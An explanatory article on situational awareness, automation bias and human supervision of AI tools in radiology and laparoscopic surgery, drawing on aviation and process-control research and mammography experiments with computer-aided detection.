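# Human–machine interaction and situational awareness in AI-supported surgery and radiology

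## Reading rooms, operating rooms and what situational awareness means there

Human–machine interaction in AI-supported surgery and radiology concerns how clinicians work with software that interprets medical images or helps guide an operation. Radiologists diagnose disease from X-rays, ultrasound, magnetic resonance images and CT (computed tomography, which builds cross-sections of the body from X-rays). In keyhole and robotic operations, surgeons also rely on images because they see the patient's organs only through a camera. The software is sometimes wrong, and clinicians sometimes ignore it when it is right, so its accuracy alone does not determine what happens to the patient.

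Much of the research relies on the concept of situational awareness, which means perceiving what matters in a changing situation, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. The term comes from military aviation. Anaesthetists brought it into medicine in the 1990s, according to the chapter *Situation Awareness* in the Neurosurgical Atlas, an online textbook for brain surgeons.

### One patient, two workplaces

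Suppose a 64-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with fever and pain under his right ribs, and a doctor orders a CT scan of his abdomen. The scanner produces several hundred thin slices and sends them to the hospital's image archive. His examination joins the worklist, a queue on the radiologist's screen. When his turn comes, the radiologist opens the slices in an image viewer, scrolls through them, measures anything that looks abnormal and compares them with earlier scans. She then dictates and signs a report, and if the matter is urgent, she also telephones the doctor. AI software may analyse the scan before anyone opens it and move it up the worklist, mark the slices in the viewer, or write a first draft of the report.

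The man's scan shows an inflamed gallbladder. The few slices that include the bottom of his lungs also show a small nodule unrelated to his pain.

In a laparoscopic cholecystectomy, a surgeon removes the gallbladder by keyhole surgery. The team makes a few small cuts, inflates the abdomen with carbon dioxide and passes in a camera, which an assistant usually holds. The surgeon watches a monitor and works with long instruments through the other cuts. She clears fat and scar tissue from the neck of the gallbladder until she can see the cystic duct, the short tube that drains it, and the artery that feeds it. She clips and cuts both, then peels the gallbladder off the liver. The danger is that she mistakes the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut, for the cystic duct. The two can look much alike and lie only a centimetre or two apart. *Two Case Reports of Biliary Tract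 Injuries during Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* notes that keyhole surgeons lose depth perception, the feel of the tissue under their fingers and, once something bleeds, much of their view. AI can colour the anatomy on the live video or follow the tips of the instruments, and in robotic surgery it could move the instruments.

The monitor shows only part of what the surgeon has to know. The Neurosurgical Atlas describes a camera-guided biopsy of a brainstem tumour in a nine-year-old boy and lists four things that the surgeon must track: the patient, the surroundings, everyone's tasks, and her own state after days on call. As the tumour comes into view, she has the music turned down. A specialist confirms that the boy's nerve signals are at their baseline, and the surgeon warns the anaesthetist before the resident takes the sample. She hears most of this information from other people, so software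 that analyses only the camera's video has no access to it.

### What the tools do, and how many there are

| What the tool does | Where it enters | What it leaves to the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Marks findings | Image viewer | Judging each mark and searching everything unmarked |
| Ranks urgency | Worklist | Reading the scans, in a changed order |
| Drafts text | Report | Checking the draft against the images |
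| Outlines anatomy | Image viewer or live video | Deciding whether the outline fits the tissue |
| Tracks instruments | Live video or navigation screen | Steering, and noticing when the displayed position drifts |
| Moves instruments | Surgical robot | Supervising and taking over |

Software that marks findings or ranks scans by urgency is an established product. *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026), a company announcement, describes software that finds lung nodules between 4 and 30 mm across on chest CT, measures them and characterises their texture. a2z Radiology AI (2026) sells urgency-ranking software in the United States that covers 26 findings on CT of the abdomen and pelvis, the kind of scan the gallbladder patient had. It flags suspicious scans so that someone reads them sooner, but a specialist still has to review every image.

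Drafting is newer, and its legal position differs by region. The same company's drafting product detects 182 findings and has European certification, but the company cannot sell it in the United States. A competitor announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that its drafting software had received a status that speeds up American review but does not permit sales.

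Most surgical robots in hospitals copy the surgeon's hand movements and make no decisions. Automating even part of an operation would make the surgeon a supervisor for that part and introduce the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who only monitor a machine tend to be slow to notice when it fails and slow to take over.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale. According to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026), the list held 1,614 devices by September 2026, of which 1,230 (76%) came under radiology. Cardiovascular medicine was second with 154. None of the 1,614 used generative AI. Surgery is not among the six largest categories Mesko gives, but this somewhat understates its share, because the FDA categorises devices by review panel and software that plans an operation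 from a CT scan may count as radiology.

Existing digital infrastructure may partly explain why radiology leads. In GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), Pouyan Golshani, a radiologist who analysed the list up to the end of 2025, points out that the field already had digital images, common file formats and systems that deliver scans to the person reading them. His study did not test that explanation, but it is plausible because operating rooms have no equivalent of the radiology worklist, where a developer can add a product.

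These counts show little beyond what companies are allowed to sell. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every device on the list in early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

### How a tool can be wrong

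Two numbers describe the accuracy of a warning tool. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease for whom the tool gives a warning. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease for whom it gives none. The table shows invented figures for 1,000 scans, 50 of them from patients with the disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI warns | 45 | 95 (false-positive suggestions) | 140 |
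| AI gives no warning | 5 (false-negative suggestions) | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 45 out of 50 and specificity 855 out of 950, so both are 90%. But the radiologist sees 140 warnings, of which only 45, about one in three, are correct, while 99.4% of the scans without a warning are free of the disease. If the disease were rarer, with 10 cases per 1,000 scans, the same tool would produce 9 correct warnings and 99 false ones. A radiologist who works with such a tool for a month has good reason to become sceptical of its warnings and comfortable when it gives none, although all five patients whose disease it missed are in the group without warnings.

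The arithmetic is harder to apply to surgery because it is unclear whether to count video frames, structures or whole operations. One mistake can also be both a false positive and a false negative. If an overlay labels the common bile duct as the cystic duct, it marks a cystic duct where there is none and gives no warning of the common bile duct.

### Three levels, and a failure at each

Most researchers use the account of situational awareness that Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, published in 1988 and developed in the 1990s. It has three levels. Perception is taking in the relevant facts, such as a shadow on a slice or a number on a monitor. Comprehension is working out what those facts mean for the task. Projection is forecasting what will happen next. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care* explains that in anaesthesia this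 means estimating how the patient's condition will develop over the next minutes and hours, early enough to get people and equipment ready.

The man's lung nodule shows how each level of situational awareness can fail in a reading room. Perception fails if the radiologist, asked about his abdomen, scrolls past the bottom of the lungs without noticing the nodule. Comprehension fails if she sees it but takes it for an old scar because she hasn't opened last year's scan, on which it was half the size. Foresight fails if she recognises and measures it but mentions it in the last line of a report about a gallbladder, not anticipating that a busy surgical team will read only the first line. Patients do miss follow-up this way. In its announcement, Qure.ai, which sells follow-up software, puts the number of nodules found in the United States at more than 1.6 million a year and claims that up to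 half never get the recommended follow-up. That figure covers every reason for a missed appointment, so it doesn't show how often a radiologist's lack of foresight is the cause.

*Non-technical skills of anaesthesia providers in Rwanda*, an observational study, describes an operating-room case in which a two-year-old girl was under anaesthesia for the removal of an object from her gullet. Two members of the anaesthesia team were busy securing her breathing tube, and neither was ventilating her. Her oxygen saturation, normally above 95%, fell to 43% on the display, but neither of them noticed until a surgeon who happened to be in the room pointed it out.

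Bile duct injuries are mostly failures of comprehension. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports that Way and colleagues analysed 252 of them in 2003 and attributed 97% primarily to a visual illusion and very few to a lack of manual skill alone. The surgeons saw a duct clearly but mistook it for a different one. *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury* notes that they did not correct themselves even when they came across something irregular. Way's group studied only operations that ended in injury, so their analysis cannot show how often surgeons fall for the same illusion but catch it in time.

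Projection is easiest to see when it succeeds, as in the brainstem case. The surgeon warned the anaesthetist before the biopsy because touching that part of the brain can abruptly change a patient's condition. If she had said nothing, the anaesthetist would have learned of the danger from the monitor, after the change had begun.

People move back and forth between the levels. A surgeon who hears that the blood pressure is dropping looks for a bleeding vessel, so her understanding guides what she perceives. This makes experts fast, but it also explains why a surgeon can hold on to a wrong idea about a duct even after seeing evidence against it.

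Engineers have used the levels of situational awareness to grade how hard surgical tasks are to automate. On the scale in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, removing dead tissue requires perception at most, suturing requires comprehension of the scene, and stopping a sudden bleed requires both projection and knowledge of anatomy.

### In one head, or across the room?

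Endsley's model describes what goes on in one person's mind. When the model is extended to teams, a team has good awareness to the degree that each member has the awareness their own job requires. The Canadian Medical Protective Association (CMPA) uses this definition and says clinical teams fall short of it when someone does not pass information on clearly, when some members have no access to it, or when two people interpret the same words differently.

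A rival school attributes situational awareness to the system as a whole. *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, by Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, uses the example of a fire. A firefighter's handheld gas analyser shows that toxic fumes have passed a threshold, and the firefighter decides to get out. The incident commander never sees the reading, but he sees the firefighter pause in a doorway, concludes that the crew is in danger and changes the plan. No one has the whole picture, and on Stanton's account no one needs it, because each person has a different purpose. The right knowledge has to become active at the right point, and one part of the system can make up for a gap in another. Similarly, in robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console with a poor view of the patient and the robot's arms. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* describes how colleagues at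 the table can compensate, provided that they stay alert and speak up.

The contentious step is crediting the gas analyser with awareness. Stanton's group mean only that the device holds information relevant to the situation. Endsley (2015), in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, replied that criticisms of her model rest on misreadings of it. She also objected that, on the distributed view, awareness would be good enough as long as it existed somewhere in the system. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues are more conciliatory in a later review, *State-of-Science*, and recommend choosing the model to suit the problem. They think models of the individual work well where a person's awareness can be judged against a known truth and there is an accepted standard of good performance.

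By that test, the individual model suits a radiologist reading a scan, where a biopsy or a later scan can often show who was right. It suits an operation less well. The distributed view explains the Rwandan case better, because the number was on the monitor but the team lacked a rule about who ventilates the child while others fix the tube. The study gave a similar explanation, that responsibility had fragmented between several people. But Endsley's objection matters once AI joins the team, because somebody with the power to act has to know what the system has found. If software marks the lung nodule and the radiologist never looks at the mark, the information is in the system but the patient is no better off.

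### Time to look again

A radiologist searches images that are mostly static. She can scroll back, consult a colleague, leave a difficult case overnight or correct a signed report the next morning. A missed nodule usually takes months to cause harm, and another scan may reveal it in that time. But she has only minutes when a stroke is suspected, and ultrasound and catheter procedures happen live.

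A surgeon changes the scene as she works on it. The tissue bleeds, shifts with each breath and looks different after each cut. She can pause, and surgical teachers urge her to, but she has to do so before she cuts. Major bile duct injuries occur in roughly 0.15% to 0.36% of gallbladder removals, according to estimates in the review of anatomy-recognition software. The consequences include sepsis, repeated operations, lasting liver damage and sometimes death.

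This difference in time determines how much checking an AI tool can leave to its user. A hospital can choose whether the radiologist sees the software's marks before, during or after her own reading, and she can take her time checking them against the unchanged slices. In surgery, an overlay on live video has to keep up with moving tissue and be right at the moment of the cut. A surgeon who doubts the overlay has to decide whether to trust it while her instruments are already around the duct.

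## What research on automation found about people who supervise machines

Pilots and plant operators supervised automatic systems decades before radiologists and surgeons did. Psychologists and engineers studied them using accident reports and simulators, and designers of medical AI now draw heavily on the results. Many themes of this research already appear in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London.

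### The work that is left over

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process industries such as chemical production, where a controller keeps temperatures and pressures on target. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, and they must also watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both watching and taking over.

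Taking over from an automatic controller requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and overcorrects. After a long time watching an automatic controller, the experienced operator may perform like a novice again. Something has usually gone wrong when an operator has to take over, so the task requires more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a sense of what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do this.

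Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Having operators write down readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem is that management installs the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, yet expects the operator to check its decisions. The operator cannot retrace them in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. A radiologist faces the same difficulty when she has to check software that a hospital bought to find nodules she would miss.

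Checking a machine's work also takes effort. Bainbridge described a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. A radiologist who reads each scan in full and then reviews every AI mark could face a similar problem.

Bainbridge ran no experiments for "Ironies of Automation", and part of the paper is prediction. She suspected that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once controlled them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. People now have the same worry about doctors who train with AI.

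### Four functions, each automated to a different degree

Judging whether automation helps or harms people is hard without knowing which part of the work the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can make each function fully manual, fully automatic, or anything in between. For deciding, a low degree of automation might mean that the computer offers options. At a higher degree, it carries out its own choice unless a person vetoes it, and at the highest, it acts alone.

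The functions are fairly independent. A doctor may choose the treatment unaided after a fully automatic diagnosis, or make the diagnosis herself and leave the dosing to a pump. The table applies the scheme to software that ranks CT scans by urgency and to an overlay that colours the anatomy during a gallbladder removal.

| Function | Urgency ranking in radiology | Anatomy overlay in surgery |
|---|---|---|
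| Acquiring information | Low: staff choose and run the scan | Low: an assistant aims the camera |
| Analysing it | High: the software looks for signs of disease | High: the software labels ducts and vessels |
| Deciding | High for the reading order, none for the diagnosis | None: the surgeon decides where to cut |
| Acting | High for the worklist, none for the patient | None |

The ranking software automates both decision and action, but only for the queue. The overlay formally automates only analysis. But a surgeon removing a gallbladder has already decided to cut the cystic duct, so labeling it for her comes close to telling her where to cut.

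Parasuraman and colleagues recommended that designers first choose the degree of automation based on its effects on people, including their workload, situational awareness, complacency and skills. They recommended that designers then consider how reliable the machine is and how much harm a wrong action would do.

### Out of the loop

Endsley, who developed the three-level account of situational awareness, tested the out-of-the-loop problem with Kiris in 1995. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice by applying stored rules, and had varying amounts of control over the decisions. The program then failed, and they had to decide for themselves. Those with poor situational awareness took longer to do so, and awareness suffered less where people had kept more control. Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including fading vigilance and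 poorer feedback. They concluded that the most likely explanation was a shift from active to passive thinking, in which people understand a situation less well because they receive a solution instead of working one out.

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) compared ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. Thirty university students watched coloured boxes drift towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They were rewarded for eliminating boxes and penalised for letting them reach the centre. They could never clear every box, so they needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation cut out three times, leaving the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the screen froze three times while the student answered questions about what was happening,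 what it meant and what would come next.

The students dealt with the most boxes when they did the planning themselves and the computer helped carry out the plan. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped devise the strategy. A fuller report on the ten levels, Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), adds that people found it harder to recover from an automation failure when they had not been carrying out the plan themselves. The division of labour that worked best in normal operation therefore prepared them poorly for failures.

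A 2014 meta-analysis looked for this trade-off across 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used rankings. It ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and again by each outcome, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A value of +1 means the outcome rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell with every increase, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship. A negative value is therefore bad for performance and awareness but good for workload.

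| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The workload result fell just short of statistical significance. The other three were significant, but of the 11 experiments that measured situational awareness, four found no effect and two found that it improved with more automation. The correlations show only how consistent the direction of each effect was, so a hospital could not use them to predict how many more errors to expect.

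The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared automation of analysis with automation that also chose the action. There, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. Apparently only two of the six experiments measured the latter, so the second figure is weaker evidence than it looks. But it fits Endsley and Kiris's finding about passive thinking, since a person who still has to choose the action must keep up with the situation.

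Many designers had hoped to avoid the trade-off with a medium degree of automation. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) explained in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that medium automation was expected to bring much of the benefit and still keep the person in the loop. Their experiment was among those with the strongest trade-off, with the degree of automation correlating at +0.91 with routine performance and −0.82 with performance after a breakdown. The meta-analysis found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without worse performance after a breakdown.

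In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley describes an "automation conundrum" in which the people overseeing a system become less aware of the situation, and less likely to be able to take over when they have to, as the system becomes more autonomous and reliable.

### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treat complacency as a consequence of how people divide their attention rather than as a character flaw. In the studies they reviewed, complacency arose when people's manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. They explain automation bias in much the same way. In both cases, the person either does not look at the information that would expose the machine's error or looks at it without taking it in.

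This can happen to a conscientious person. If the machine was right the last hundred times she checked it, another check seems like a poor use of time when another screen needs attention. If she skips it and nothing bad happens, she has a little more reason to skip the next one, and she may do so without ever having decided to trust the machine completely.

*Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an analysis of 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992. Failure to monitor was the most common situational awareness error, most often because of distraction by another task. Gawron gives the example of an Eastern Air Lines jet that crashed near Miami in 1972 after losing height while its crew were preoccupied with a landing-gear light. The 143 incidents came from a reporting scheme, so they are better evidence of how monitoring fails than of how often it fails.

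Personality may also affect how well people monitor machines. Gawron describes an experiment in which 40 students monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks by hand. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency were worse at monitoring. But high scorers also reported more boredom and many more everyday lapses, such as overlooking road signs, so the questionnaire may partly measure how attentive people are in general.

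People also do not reliably adjust when a machine starts to fail. In another experiment that Gawron reviews, students could choose whether to let a computer sort characters into letters and numbers. The proportion using it did not drop after it failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing, though calibrated trust would have required them to stop.

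### False alarms and silent ones

A machine that warns too often causes a different kind of neglect. The tool described earlier gives 9 true warnings and 99 false ones when the disease is rare, so about 11 in 12 interruptions are unnecessary. A busy clinician has good reason to respond to fewer warnings, but she cannot skip only the false ones because they look just like the true ones. If she ignores half the warnings at random, she will on average ignore half the true ones.

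She may do better than that if she can use other information about the case to judge which warnings to take seriously. But this means doing part of the assessment that the warning was supposed to prompt, while other work is waiting. The developer can raise the threshold so that the tool warns less often, but it will then miss more disease.

People can also be misled when an automated system gives no warning. Kaber and Endsley cite a Northwest Airlines MD-80 that crashed at Detroit in 1987 because its flaps and slats, the wing panels that add lift at low speed, were in the wrong position for take-off. The aircraft's automatic system for warning of this error failed, and the crew, who relied on it, did not check the settings themselves. Only one person on board survived. In medical terms, the missing warning was a false negative, and nothing in the cockpit showed whether the system had failed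 or had found no error.

### Strasbourg, 1992

Automation can also work as designed while its users misunderstand what it is doing. On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was descending towards Strasbourg. Its pilots could use the same knob to set the descent as an angle in degrees or as a vertical speed in feet per minute, and the display shortened the vertical speed to two digits. A descent of 3.3 degrees and one of 3,300 feet per minute therefore differed on the display by little more than a decimal point.

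Endsley lists the accident as a possible mode error, in which the crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed of about 145 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is roughly 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have come down about four times as fast as intended. It hit a mountain, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. The official French inquiry considered a confusion of modes fairly probable but could not prove it.

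If that explanation is right, the crew's failure was in comprehension. They could see the number but misunderstood what it meant, much as surgeons who injure a bile duct usually see the duct clearly but mistake it for another. More practice at flying by hand might have helped the crew recover, but it would not have helped them recognize which mode they were in.

### What designers took from this

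The experiments on passive thinking suggest keeping the person active. A designer can do this by leaving some decisions to the person or by occasionally handing work back. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes handing work back as a well-established way to prevent complacency. A review for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, found that adaptive automation, which changes the division of labour as conditions change, generally improved both task performance and operators' understanding of the automation, although the research was limited. A radiology department could hand work back by withholding the AI's marks on some scans, provided that this did not put those patients at a disadvantage.

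Designers try to make the machine's state and limits visible. Bainbridge pointed out that a good controller can hide a developing fault by compensating until the fault is too large to correct, and she recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 whose autopilot kept compensating for a failing engine. The pilots did not realise how much it was correcting, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet towards the Pacific before they regained control. In surgery, an overlay that has lost track of the tissue should disappear or change appearance, because the surgeon may otherwise keep using an outline that no longer fits.

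According to slides on a NASA website, showing people what the automation is doing can reduce the losses when it fails without giving up the benefits when it works. The slides label this "a free lunch?" But Bainbridge pointed out that people remember information better when they have had to think about it, so a display that is effortless to understand may teach them little that they can use in an emergency. Designers may have to compromise between showing the machine's state clearly and keeping the user thinking.

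Operators need enough time to take over from a machine, so Bainbridge's advice depended on how fast things go wrong. If a process can safely run on for several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is happening. If there is less time, thoroughly rehearsed responses can help the operator act quickly enough. If there are only seconds, the machine has to respond by itself, and if engineers cannot make it do so reliably and the consequences would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. By this standard, a surgical robot that hands back control during a bleed needs a way to hold the situation stable while the surgeon works out what has happened.

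Bainbridge thought that people needed alarms to catch rare events quickly, and she was even prepared to have alarms that monitor other alarms. But she warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse operators, and she wanted systems that help them find the source of the trouble. For medical AI, this means limiting alarms with all the warnings a clinician receives in a day in mind, because ten products that each have a tolerable rate of false-positive suggestions may together produce too many.

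### Where the comparison with medicine is weak

Some researchers doubt that these findings describe even the industries they came from. Fourteen of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students. Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to a commentary by Kaber, agree with him that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that research should move away from constrained, artificial situations. Many people now supervise automation while driving, and Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe mixed findings about whether partly automated driving changes mental workload.

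Delayed feedback adds to the difficulty in medicine. Bainbridge noted that people controlling a process by hand often see the results within seconds, soon enough to correct mistakes. A surgeon sees bleeding immediately, but an injured bile duct may go unnoticed for days, and a radiologist may not learn about a missed nodule for months, if at all. She could use a tool for a year without finding out which kinds of case it gets wrong. Experience alone is therefore unlikely to give her calibrated trust, and the hospital would have to collect the outcomes and show them to her.

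There is often no agreed right answer at the time of the decision. The students in Kaber and Endsley's experiment could see whether a box had reached the centre, but two radiologists can disagree about whether a faint shadow is a nodule, and they may need a biopsy or a later scan to settle it. If the software also disagrees with them, that doesn't show which of the three is wrong.

Several of the experiments on failure tested how well people worked after the automation had stopped. Medical software can break down too, but the more worrying case is a wrong answer about one patient, presented in the same format as the right answers about everyone else. The clinician first has to realise that they need to take over. The correlation of −0.34 concerns how people perform once they are back in manual control, so it is of little use in predicting whether a radiologist would spot a wrong mark.

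Patients vary more than aircraft do. Two aircraft of the same model behave much alike. The manufacturer can test and describe their limits, and a pilot can learn how the autopilot behaves in a particular mode. Patients differ in anatomy, earlier operations and other diseases, and hospitals differ in their scanners. A tool that is right 95% of the time overall may do much worse on people with scarring from previous surgery. A surgeon who has watched an overlay perform well on 50 ordinary gallbladders has learned little about how it will do on a badly inflamed one.

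## When the AI is wrong and the radiologist follows

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the radiologist misses something because the software did not mark it, as may be the case when she scrolls past the gallbladder patient's unmarked lung nodule. In a commission error, she reports something because the software wrongly marked it, as may be the case when it marks a harmless blood vessel as a nodule and she orders another scan.

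The words "may have" are needed because people and software can make the same mistake independently. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, trace both terms to Mosier and colleagues, and count an error as a commission error only when someone gives up a correct judgement for a wrong automated one. To establish that, a researcher has to know what the radiologist would have decided without the AI.

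Most of the experiments below use mammograms (breast X-rays). Screening programmes take them in a standard format, and a biopsy or a later screening round usually shows who had cancer. The person reading them, who in Britain may be a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer, decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. None of the experiments involved surgeons.

### The first generation of marks

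Computer-aided detection (CAD), the forerunner of today's AI, was marking mammograms in the 1990s. One product, R2 ImageChecker, marked around 90% of cancers but placed about two marks on the average case, so most of its marks were false alarms. In a British trial, 50 readers interpreted 180 cases with and without it, and on average it made no significant difference to their sensitivity or specificity.

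*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined how readers behave when the tool fails, which the trial had too few failures to show. The researchers assembled 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, of which the tool had missed 20. It had put no marks on nine of these and had marked only the wrong places on the other 11. Twenty readers from the trial read the set with the tool's marks and recalled only 52% of the cancers. The cancers might simply have been hard to see, so the researchers gave the same cases, without marks, to 19 other readers.

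| Type of case | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The cancers were hard to detect. Experienced readers who knew where to look thought some were invisible, and the researchers classed six as probably undetectable. When those six are excluded, readers recognised 33% of the remaining unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it.

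The researchers had not planned the second group, so they could not assign readers at random. The group with CAD also did slightly worse on correctly marked cancers and slightly better on healthy women, which suggests that its readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. But general reluctance does not easily explain why the gap was much larger for unmarked cancers than for correctly marked ones.

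The readers did not seem to notice how badly the tool was doing. Only 10 of the 20 returned a questionnaire. Four of them thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed the original trial to look for effects hidden by its average result. They rated each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it unaided, and scored each reader by the proportion of cancers recalled minus the proportion of healthy women recalled, so that 1 was perfect and 0 was no better than chance. CAD raised the 44 weaker readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the six best readers' sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers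 by 14.5 points.

The second figure is based on about 90 pairs of readings, and the researchers set the boundaries between groups after seeing the results. They also identified the best readers from the same unaided readings that served as the baseline, so some of the fall could be good luck that did not repeat. They considered this unlikely because readers' overall scores were only weakly related to their sensitivity. The analysis is exploratory, but it shows how a trial can find no average effect from a tool that helps some readers and harms others.

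### Ratings from an AI that did not exist

Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and colleagues tested what happens when the software offers a verdict as well as marks. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps decide a patient's next steps. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI's. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

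| Radiologists' experience | Purported AI rating correct | Purported AI rating wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the rating on the screen was right, so experience mattered mainly when the rating was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, got fewer than half of those cases right. The display included a heat map, but it did not prevent these errors.

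These drops overstate the harm from wrong advice. The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the first column includes any help they got from correct ones. A wrong BI-RADS category is also not necessarily a missed cancer, and a product that was wrong on 30% of cases would probably not stay in use for long. A more recent experiment in Milan also used deliberately wrong recommendations, and readers followed them about a third of the time, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

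### Ten readers and an eye tracker

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Nottingham, tested commercial AI software with ten readers from the British screening programme and recorded where they looked. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, read the same cases with marks from Lunit's software, which scores suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and displayed every region that scored at least 10.

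The team chose cases on which the software was often wrong. It had missed the cancer in 14 of the 40 women who had it and made false marks in 14 of the 20 healthy women. The journal *Radiology* published the full study in July 2026.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from roughly ten cancers detected to five or six. But on the 14 healthy women whose mammograms the AI wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers recalled fewer of these women when they could see the false marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the software put three marks. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when reading unaided, but only two did with the AI.

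Readers' eyes also moved differently when the AI was wrong. On cancers that the AI missed, readers made fewer fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot), falling from 0.47 per second without AI to 0.44 with it. On mammograms of healthy women that the AI falsely marked, fixations shortened from 0.56 seconds without AI to 0.54 with it. Neither measure changed when the AI was right. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib's team interprets the first result as reduced search effort and the second as a quicker, more superficial look at false marks.

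In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, goes further and writes that the eye-tracking data explained why readers missed cancers. The differences seem too small to explain this. Over 25 seconds of reading, the drop in fixation rate amounts to less than one fixation, while the median reader missed nearly half of the cancers she had previously caught. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless.

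### Why a missing mark reassures

Alberdi and colleagues had already proposed two ways in which a missing mark could mislead a reader. She may stop searching too early and never see the cancer, which is a failure of perception. Or she may see an ambiguous shadow and dismiss it because the software hasn't marked it, which is a failure of comprehension. In the second case she is using the tool to judge what she has found, although its makers designed it only to help her find things.

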